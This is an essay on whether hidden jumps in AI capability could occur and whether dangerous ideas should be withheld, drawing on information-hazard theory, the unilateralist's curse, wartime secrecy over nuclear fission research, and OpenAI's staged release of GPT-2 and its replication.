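# Hidden Jumps in AI Capability and the Arguments for and against Discussing Them Openly

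## What can be hidden, and what makes an idea dangerous to share

A capability jump is a gain in AI ability much larger than the previous trend would predict for that date. The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems use new models internally before selling them, so outsiders usually learn of a gain late, and from the company that made it. Much of the concern is about general agency, the ability to pursue goals over many steps and across many kinds of task with little supervision. Could a jump in that ability happen without outsiders noticing? If such a jump would be dangerous, should people with ideas about how to cause one keep those ideas to themselves?

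The dilemma of whether to keep quiet about a dangerous idea is older than AI. Physicists faced it over nuclear fission in 1939, and biologists have faced it repeatedly over altered viruses. Much of the vocabulary in the AI debate comes from biosecurity, computer security and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### The argument for restriction

The case for restricting discussion has three premises and a conclusion.

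1. A few ideas could produce a large gain in what AI systems can do.
2. That gain could happen out of sight.
3. Spreading the ideas would help careless developers more than careful ones.
4. So people should restrict detailed discussion of those ideas.

Some critics doubt that a few ideas could do so much. They think progress comes mostly from scale, meaning more data and more computing power ("compute"), and that clever modifications tend to stop helping as models get bigger. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about whether research into the inner workings of models also makes them more capable, knew of no advance credited to such research that had lasted as models grew. But the same discussion produced a short list of structural ideas that did last, including attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of its input. The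 commenter conceded that good ideas may be rare and still matter enormously.

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles every 8.4 months on average, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. That looks more like the result of many modest improvements than of one sudden insight, although an average over several years would smooth out a jump if there had been one.

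Other critics accept that ideas matter but doubt that anyone could hide the result, because training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, a large staff and investors who expect news.

The premise about careless developers is harder to assess. In the slides of a talk, Bostrom (2017) observed that openness narrows the gap between the leading developer and the others. A leader that is well ahead can use some of that time to work on safety, and publication shortens its lead. But publication also reaches people doing alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and many of them have no other way to learn what the leading companies know. In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, one participant argued that improving models is easier than understanding them and attracts more people and stronger incentives,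 so shared insights would mostly feed capability research, the work that makes AI systems able to do more. Another commenter saw no reason to think that studying a model's internals was especially likely to improve its abilities, and thought it enough to hold back specific findings that looked dangerous. They disagree about how much the shared research would help capability work, and argument alone won't settle that.

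Someone could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because the argument leaves out the harm that restriction can do. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes a case from 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. They understandably withheld the genetic sequence because no treatment existed, but this also limited how many groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original findings on the sequence and the antitoxins.

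The argument has a further gap, because its premise and its conclusion concern different kinds of secrecy. The premise is that a gain can happen out of sight, so that outsiders do not know how capable a system is, while the conclusion recommends keeping ideas secret so that outsiders do not know how to build it. Either kind of secrecy can exist without the other. A company can let the public use a model without telling anyone how it trained the model. Every ingredient of a jump can also be in published papers while one company discovers that they work remarkably well together and says nothing.

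It is therefore consistent to want companies to disclose their gains and everybody to be discreet about methods. A post published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, makes a similar distinction between technical information, such as source code, and strategic information, such as goals and forecasts, and recommends judging each separately. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, likewise treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as different questions, and finds openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good in both the short and the long run. The separation is imperfect, though, because rivals who hear of a gain learn that it is possible.

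### How a jump can stay out of sight

The most common kind of hidden jump comes from steady internal progress that the public sees only when a company releases a model. The release gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best public one, measured in time or test scores. Suppose a company's internal models improve by one point a month on some test. If the company releases a model every quarter, the public sees steps of three points. If it then releases nothing for a year, the public sees a twelve-point jump in a single day, though people inside the company noticed nothing unusual. The steps also grow if internal progress speeds up, as the independent evaluator METR concluded in 2026 that it had at Anthropic. At three points a month, each quarterly release would be nine points better than the last.

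A small group might instead find a new method that makes progress depart from even the company's own trend line. At first, perhaps only ten people in a company of thousands would need to know about it, and that number could shrink as AI systems take over more of the research. The main obstacle to secrecy is that leading developers rely on huge, expensive clusters of chips, which, as Kembery notes, makes capable models difficult to hide. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or running a secret experiment, and the obstacle weakens further if the new method needs less compute. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years, and extrapolates that matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car by 2029, but warns that the trend may not hold.

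A developer can also fail to notice what its own model can do. People keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, such as better instructions, connections to software tools, or a little extra training. For instance, a language model may do far more as an agent, connected to tools and run in a loop to carry out tasks, than it does in a chat window. Kembery suggests thinking of a high-water mark instead of a frontier, because the older models below it still matter. When a developer hasn't noticed an ability, its employees have no secret to leak, and a safety test will miss the ability unless the tester happens to draw it out. If the model is already on thousands of private computers, anyone who finds and posts a way to draw out the ability makes it available on every copy, and nobody can undo that.

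The effects of a hidden gain in capability depend on who does not know about it. If the public does not know, it has no say in decisions that may affect it greatly. It may be better if rivals do not know, since a rival that hears of a breakthrough has a reason to race. A government that does not know cannot prepare, and if most of a company's staff do not know, few people can raise the alarm. The worst case is arguably a developer that does not know what its own model can do, because it will not build safeguards against abilities it has not seen. These groups may also find out at different times, and a rival that hires a company's engineers may know about a gain long before the government does.

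### Information hazards

The standard definition of an information hazard comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which describes it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This excludes lies and mistakes. Many of the hazards Bostrom lists harm the people who know the information. Writers on AI forums sometimes use the narrower term *exfohazard* for information that is safe for the person who knows it but dangerous if it spreads further. Three of Bostrom's categories matter most for AI.

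A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The nearest equivalents in AI are source code and a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous to share even without detailed instructions. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Similarly, a sentence about how to train an AI system could be enough for a company that already has the engineers and the chips.

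An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that was already public. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, so a signal about where to look is valuable. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples. Japan learned from the Geneva protocols against biological weapons that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. The biosecurity paper *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* omits citations from one passage, on the view that each link to a published hazard makes it a little easier to find. AI researchers publish far more than anyone can read, so pointing out which obscure paper matters might help an adversary more than publishing it did.

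Secrecy is also risky because it can draw attention to the idea being hidden. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the effort will infer that the idea is valuable. A public argument over whether someone should have posted something brings it to more people's attention.

None of this shows that anyone should withhold anything. Bostrom catalogued possible harms and explicitly declined to weigh them against the benefits of information. Lewis and colleagues go some way towards weighing them by comparing a dangerous project to a puzzle. The hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to reveal, and any piece is less hazardous when more of the others remain unknown. If many companies have the chips, data and engineers for a jump and lack only the training method, the method is the most hazardous piece to reveal. If they lack everything else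 as well, publishing the method adds little danger for now. The hardest piece may be practical know-how that researchers seldom write down, rather than an idea.

### How much a disclosure gives away

"Publishing an idea" covers a range of acts, and the table orders them by how much they give away.

| What someone discloses | What the recipient still lacks | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| That a gain is possible | Nearly everything except a reason to try | Capable rivals who doubted it was worth the money |
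| How well it works | The method | Rivals deciding how much to invest |
| The research direction | The details, and knowledge of what fails | Skilled groups choosing among many options |
| The full method | Engineering, data and compute | Well-equipped groups that lacked the insight |
| The trained model | Only the means to run and adapt it | Groups that could never afford to train one |

The danger depends on who receives the information, so it does not rise steadily from top to bottom. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it. This zone differs for each part of a publication. A strong scientific insight helps highly skilled groups that were already close to finding it. Code helps less skilled groups, since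 stronger ones could rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help people who can't afford to train a model. A leading company may need little more than the news that something works, while a hobbyist can't use that news but could do a great deal with the finished model.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about people who intend harm. The argument for restriction is about carelessness, which they discuss briefly in an appendix. They suggest that their framework also applies to negligent users, with one important change. The danger then comes from a defect in the technology itself, so researchers may be able to fix it before they publish. A careless developer may also need only a warning. In 2001 Australian researchers found that adding one gene to mousepox let the virus kill vaccinated mice. Lewis and colleagues recount that the Australian government judged publication safer, largely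 because another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. The equivalent in AI would be a company that sets off a jump by accident because nobody told it the jump was possible.

### Counterfactual lead time

How much harm a disclosure does also depends on when other people would have had the idea anyway. Counterfactual lead time is how much earlier they get it because someone published it:

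lead time = earliest date by any other route − date of publication

Suppose a company publishes a training method in January. A rival would have discovered the method on its own in October, but it would already have learned it in May from an engineer it hired from the company. Publication therefore gave the rival the method four months sooner, rather than nine.

The measure builds on what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, meaning that a would-be attacker obtains the knowledge even without the publication. This can happen by several routes, including independent discovery, sharing between attackers, and publication by somebody else. They argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore the possibility that somebody else will, and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten laboratories each publish because another would have done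 so anyway, all ten will publish, and each will have been right about the others. Publication by others should be counted when forecasting what one paper will change, but not when choosing a norm.

Lead time differs from one recipient to the next, so a single figure can mislead. It may be nearly zero for the strongest rival and several years for a small group. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against looking only at the most capable actors when arguing that publication changes nothing. Lead time also matters for defenders. If a method would have reached every serious developer within four months, but safety researchers outside the companies only after two years, publishing it may help the safety researchers more.

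A leader may also find it hard to extend its lead. Writing about military technology, Bostrom raised the possibility that secrets leak faster as the gap between leader and follower widens, so that nobody can stay more than about one generation ahead. A country that rushed to the next weapon would then gain little lasting advantage and would help its enemies advance too. If the same holds for AI, a company that pushes ahead in secret gains less time than it expects.

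### The unilateralist's curse

Several people who have the same dangerous idea may release it even if all of them want to do the right thing. The reason is purely statistical, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. An act tends to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can do it alone, which they call the unilateralist's curse. The problem is worse when nobody can undo the act, as with publishing an idea, but a milder form remains even when somebody can.

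Let *n* people hold the idea independently, and suppose that releasing it would in fact be harmful. Each has a probability *p* of misjudging it as harmless and publishing. One person holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has a 10% chance of misjudging the harmful idea and releasing it, five people all hold back with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the idea gets out 41% of the time. With twenty people, it gets out 88% of the time. The risk rises because there are more chances for someone to be wrong, even though no individual is more reckless.

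In the fuller model of Bostrom and colleagues, each person's estimate is the true value of the act plus a random error, so *p* depends on how bad the act is. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the act for a beneficial one, and with four people the chance of release is roughly half. Very harmful acts are easier to recognise, so the curse is strongest for acts that are only mildly harmful.

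The percentages depend on the assumptions that errors are independent and that everyone is acting for the common good, and both fit AI poorly. People who read the same forums and trust the same experts will tend to be wrong together, so twenty of them may behave more like five. This correlation makes the formula overstate the risk. Companies competing for customers also have commercial motives, which make the formula understate the risk.

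Bostrom and colleagues propose three ways for people in this position to make themselves less likely to act alone. They can pool their reasoning, though discussing a dangerous idea may itself disclose it. They can require stronger evidence before acting, and raise that standard as the number of people who could act increases. Or they can defer to a group decision, such as a majority vote. If five people each have an independent 10% chance of error, a majority of them will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

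Deferring to the most cautious person creates the opposite problem to the unilateralist's curse, because too little gets shared. If any one of five reviewers can block a paper, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a useful paper for a harmful one, they will block 41% of useful papers. Twenty such reviewers will block 88%. Bostrom and colleagues recognised this problem and cited the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adopted nondisclosure by default, under which results stay internal unless someone decides to release them. This policy can lead to the same problem if every release needs everyone's consent. A mistaken block can be reversed the next year, unlike a mistaken publication, but the delay is still a real loss if the paper would have helped make the next model safer.

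History complicates the case for caution. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not be better off if people had always followed their principle, because much of what now counts as progress began with people whom most of their contemporaries opposed. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission. Citing Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman among others, it argues that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further, and that anyone who wants restraint should point to a specific harm. These examples may be unrepresentative, since people remember the lone dissenters who turned out to be right. Several commenters replied that technology now makes individual mistakes larger and harder to reverse. Another suggested a compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." The post accepts that weapons technology warrants special caution,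 so much of the disagreement is about whether a method for making AI more capable belongs in that category.

An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) discusses at greater length another worry, that conformity helps already powerful groups act together. It discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. If the officials with access had voted, they would probably have opposed the leak, and the citizens who most wanted the information would have had no say. An employee who knows of a secret jump at an AI company would be in much the same position. The draft suggests counting outsiders' views as well, which is far easier when the secret is a gain in capability than when it is an idea. The public can say in advance that it would want to know if a company's models had suddenly become much more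 capable, but it can hardly judge whether a particular method is safe to publish without seeing it.

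## Nuclear fission research goes secret

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process they called fission. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, and possibly a bomb. The discovery had come from a Berlin laboratory, and war with Germany looked likely. A handful of physicists tried to keep further results out of print, failing in 1939 but largely succeeding in 1940.

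### An agreement that needed everyone

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933. He patented it the next year and got the British government to keep the patent secret. Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and concluded that the patent neither hid the technology nor interested the military, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, points out that the patent relied on a nuclear process nobody had yet found, so other physicists had fair reason to think Szilard was a bit of a crank.

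Once physicists knew about fission, the idea of a chain reaction was obvious. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that three other physicists thought of it independently within about a week. Nobody could have kept the general idea secret for long, but the number of neutrons each fission released was still unknown, and few laboratories could measure it.

Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what happened next from letters, cables and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might need to withhold results, and that a cable would follow if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed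 with no cable, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and estimated about two neutrons per fission. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

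The promised cable finally went to Paris at the end of March. Under the proposed plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but printing would be delayed and manuscripts would circulate among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists agreed. Niels Bohr also joined, though he doubted that the plan would work.

The French refused. Their cable said the proposal came too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work in Washington. But that work concerned a harmless side effect, and the Washington group had promised to cooperate. Joliot-Curie's team also refused because they disliked secrecy in principle, thought a bomb was many years away, and worried that losing the race to publish would cost them funding for nuclear power. And they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to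 come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia.

On 22 April 1939 Frédéric Joliot's team published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Weart credits it with prompting officially supported research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one group's decision was enough to end the agreement. But besides misjudging the danger, the French believed that others would publish if they did not, reasoning that Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to set aside. That belief was also wrong. The French imagined laboratories everywhere racing them to detect the neutrons, but Weart found only one other group doing a similar experiment, the Columbia group that was asking them to wait.

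### The journals agree to wait

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while Americans mostly continued. Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940. In late May, Louis Turner at Princeton told him he had worked out that a reactor should turn ordinary uranium into a new element capable of fission. This element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, though no such effort existed. A month earlier, an admiral attending the government's uranium committee had suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

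On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made neptunium, the first step on Turner's route. They hadn't seen its connection to fission, and Szilard had just persuaded Turner to hold back the paper that explained it. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, already had a solution. As chair of a new subcommittee of the National Research Council, he wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper related to fission before printing it. His committee would clear the harmless papers for publication and circulate the rest to a limited number of researchers. The withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American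 publication on fission, without government involvement.

Unlike Szilard's plan, Breit's came from a respected institution and protected the authors' claims to priority. France was also falling to the German army as the letters went out. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

### What the graphite result was worth

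The best-known success of this secrecy involved graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was fairly easy to get, while the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed remarkably few neutrons. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper, but he gave way when George Pegram, the group's senior administrator, also asked. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption. The German programme gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. Weart thought publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

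Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and found a messier story. Bothe measured the typical distance *L* that neutrons diffused through graphite before something absorbed them, and calculated absorption from

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

Here σₐ and σₛ express how likely a nucleus is to absorb or scatter a neutron, and *N* is the number of atoms in a given volume. The Germans and Americans both used a value for σₛ, measured at Columbia in 1935, that was about a fifth too low, so the formula overstated absorption.

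Bothe measured his graphite at 9.2 millibarns, the unit for these likelihoods. He burned some of it, measured the ash, and attributed only 1.7 to impurities. That left about 7.5 for carbon itself, and German calculations suggested that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Park and colleagues put the true figures at about 7.7 for his graphite, roughly what he measured, and 3.2 for pure carbon, less than half his estimate. Most of the difference between the graphite and pure carbon came from boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly and partly escapes when graphite burns, something nobody fully understood until the 1950s.

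Fermi's figure of 3.0 was nearly correct for pure carbon, even though he had measured ordinary commercial graphite. Park and colleagues attribute this to errors in his method. Graphite became practical in America only after physicists learned in the winter of 1941–42 that a Pennsylvania company was using unusually pure petroleum coke. Germany had nothing comparable, and its steelmakers were desperate for coke of any kind. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew that Bothe's sample contained boron but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

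This account explains the army's decision convincingly, but it is less helpful for judging what German physicists might have done with Fermi's figure in 1940, when Bothe was still hopeful about graphite and a colleague was proposing to make pure carbon from sugar. However, Ord reports that Soviet physicists published graphite's merits as a moderator in the *Physical Review* that year, and that countries that could have used the information seem not to have noticed.

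Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because it fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Szilard could not have known in 1940 that Germany would run short of good coke, and given what he knew, withholding one number was a precaution with little downside. It still did some harm, because British scientists also dismissed graphite until the Americans corrected them.

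### Silence and spies

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, tried to keep up with uranium research during the war. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject had vanished from foreign journals, and concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were building a bomb. In 1942 he wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project. The Nuclear Museum says the letter contained pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. Kurchatov did not reply, so Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

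Flyorov could draw this inference from the silence because physicists had published regularly until then. The Soviet government had also received an earlier warning. In February 1941 another physicist, V.A. Maslov, urged the defence commissar to start a weapons programme, relying mostly on research published abroad (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, 1941). *Bomb Geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, attributes the Kremlin's growing interest to intelligence reports that arrived after the German invasion that June. By the time Flyorov wrote to Stalin, Soviet spies had already supplied a summary of a secret British report on how to build a bomb.

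In August 1945 the American government released an official history, the Smyth Report, to set out what scientists could and could not discuss. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a technical problem the government had meant to keep secret, and the second version left it out. Ord writes that Soviet readers compared the two line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

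How long a secret lasted depended on what it was and who was looking for it. The dates below come mostly from Ord.

| Information | Who lacked it | How they got it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons per fission (Columbia, March 1939) | Everyone outside the agreement | French paper, April 1939 | About five weeks |
| Plutonium as a bomb material (Turner, May 1940) | Germany | Its own scientists, July 1940 | About two months |
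| Plutonium as a bomb material (Turner, May 1940) | Soviet Union | Spies, March 1943 | Nearly three years |
| British report on how to build a bomb (July 1941) | Soviet Union | Spy, September 1941 | About two months |
| Best reactor layout (Szilard, July 1939) | Germany | First tried in February 1945 | More than five years |

The Germans thought of plutonium only weeks after the neptunium letter appeared, so the letter may have helped them, although Ord believes they overlooked it. The secret in the table that lasted longest was the practical matter of how to arrange the uranium in a reactor. German physicists knew what a reactor was, but they spent years arranging the uranium in layers when separate lumps in a lattice would have worked better.

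Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes within about two months to two years, though by his own dates plutonium took longer. Spying is often thought to have saved the Soviet Union one or two years. He concludes that if even wartime laboratories leaked this quickly, a company that plans to build a powerful AI system first and make it safe afterwards will have almost no lead left for safety work. He concedes that Soviet intelligence had unusual advantages, including many recruits who sympathised with communism, though an AI company can also lose secrets when its engineers leave.

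The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak. The American public learned its purpose when the United States bombed Hiroshima, long after Soviet intelligence had found out. A very large project can evidently stay hidden from the public even after a determined rival has discovered it.

### Secret from birth

The physicists who began the censorship expected it to be temporary. Wellerstein describes how individual restraint gradually gave way to review by journals, then to civilian government secrecy, and finally to military control. In September 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, warned President Truman that America could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. He thought the real secret of the bomb was in the details of construction and manufacturing.

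Congress nevertheless made secrecy permanent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on making or using the nuclear material that fuels them, unless the government has declassified it. The information is "born secret", so nobody has to classify it first. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) pointed out that the government didn't have to show that anyone had leaked it either. Even a person who worked out a weapon design independently could break the law by publishing it.

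Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, came close to doing that in an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he relied on interviews and unclassified literature, and made some errors. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government sued to stop publication.

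In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He accepted that some of the material was public, but found that nobody had put the key concepts together correctly in print. He wrote that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work. He also saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. He thought wrongly blocking the article would damage press freedom, which people could later repair, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

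It turned out that officials had declassified two reports by mistake, one of which contained all three concepts at issue. Both had sat for several years on open shelves in the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still kept the injunction, because Warren could not tell whether foreign agents had read the reports and ruled that an accidental release did not put them in the public domain. Meanwhile, newspapers had started running their own articles about the hydrogen bomb, partly because of the case. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* recounts that the government gave up the case after others published the secret, and that *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that November.

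Morland's experience shows that a secret is poorly protected when its pieces are scattered across public sources. That might not have mattered much because, as Warren's opinion explains, a country with Morland's article would still have needed a large industry and a team of capable scientists, and in 1979 only five countries had the hydrogen bomb.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

People often compare secret AI development to the Manhattan Project, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has done. The comparison is weakest on the number of people who would have to cooperate. In 1939 few laboratories could do the crucial experiments, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor. Even then, a single refusal was enough to end the agreement. Far more people can now test an idea about how to train or use a language model, and they can post the results online without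 an editor's approval. Any treaty to restrict AI research, such as those some groups have drafted, would have to apply to many of them.

The need for physical materials and facilities made nuclear secrecy easier, because most countries could not have built a bomb even with a complete description of one. Scientific research took up only about 8% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while two-thirds went on building facilities. The American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of uranium, and by the end of the war America and Britain controlled around 90% of the world's high-grade ore.

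Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but they have many ordinary uses. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can also copy them at almost no cost, which nobody can do with a bomb. The comparison therefore holds best for ideas that only a company with a huge data centre could use, and poorly for ideas about getting more out of an existing model.

Money was already a problem in 1939, when the French physicists feared for their funding. Szilard later suggested paying young physicists extra to make up for the papers they could not publish. But there was no commercial market for atomic bombs, and the war gave most of the physicists a common enemy. AI companies, by contrast, profit from keeping a method away from competitors, which may slow its spread without any appeal to conscience, but they also profit from selling whatever the method makes possible. Once a product is on sale,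 every rival can learn from it that the capability is achievable. Similarly, the Soviet Union learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could be built, and immediately expanded its programme.

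## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT but was then a fairly obscure research laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2. It published a paper on how the model worked but withheld the finished model. This was nearly the opposite of what physicists did in 1940, when they withheld measurements and ideas because no one had built a bomb yet.

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in a piece of text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. Both the model and its training data were more than ten times the size of their predecessors. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more in fairly convincing prose, though it usually needed a few tries and sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning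 under water. It also beat the previous records on many language tests without any training for them.

Along with the paper, OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth the size of the full model, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped the decision would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss what such models might do.

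The decision was very unpopular. Clark (2024), OpenAI's former policy director, recalled in *Import AI 375* that people had seen it as strange marketing, a breach of academic norms, or plain naivety. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites one critic who thought withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype.

### Four stages in nine months

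OpenAI then released larger versions one at a time, so that people could study each before the next came out. It first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later revised them to the figures below. The date of the final release comes from Synced (2019).

| Date in 2019 | Size of the model released | OpenAI's assessment at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Some researchers could reproduce the full model |
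| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. A Cornell team found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out some of GPT-2's better samples. In a later Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10, and that of the next largest 6.72. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the largest model. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that a little extra training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists and others.

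Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. Its detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. The difference matters because people still wrote most of the text online. Suppose a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the machine's posts and 95% of the human ones. It will flag 95 of the machine's posts, along with 495 written by people.

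By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code for doing so and no actual cases. It cautioned that it could not know about every threat. The lack of observed misuse was weak evidence about the full model because OpenAI had only just released it, although a comparable copy had been public since August.

### Two attempts to copy the model

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was the first person to announce a full-sized copy of GPT-2. In his June 2019 post, *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google had given him free use of a computing cluster more powerful than OpenAI's. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

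Leahy could have overturned OpenAI's decision alone, which is how the unilateralist's curse arises, but he asked for objections first. The forum post *The hacker learns to trust* records what followed. He talked with OpenAI staff for an hour and came away better informed but still inclined to release his model. He changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI. Leahy still believed most of his original case, but he now thought that somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before that happened.

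Little was lost when Leahy held back his copy of GPT-2, because it was poor. In an *Addendum* he explained that he had made mistakes in testing it, including letting training data into the test. On one standard test of word prediction, where a lower score is better, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model 109. He doubted that it could write even as well as the smallest version OpenAI had released. A commenter on the forum post called the decision purely symbolic, and Leahy agreed. His failure is still informative, because he was a capable student with the paper and ample hardware. He blamed differences between his training setup and OpenAI's, which OpenAI had not fully published.

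Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, got much further. In August they and their colleagues published *OpenGPT-2* and released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that performed about as well as the original on most of their tests. Google again provided the computing time, which they valued at about $50,000. Neither student had worked on language models before. They rebuilt the training data by following links from Reddit, as OpenAI had done, and adapted code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Most of Grover's training settings worked without much change, so another team's publication supplied much of what OpenAI had held back.

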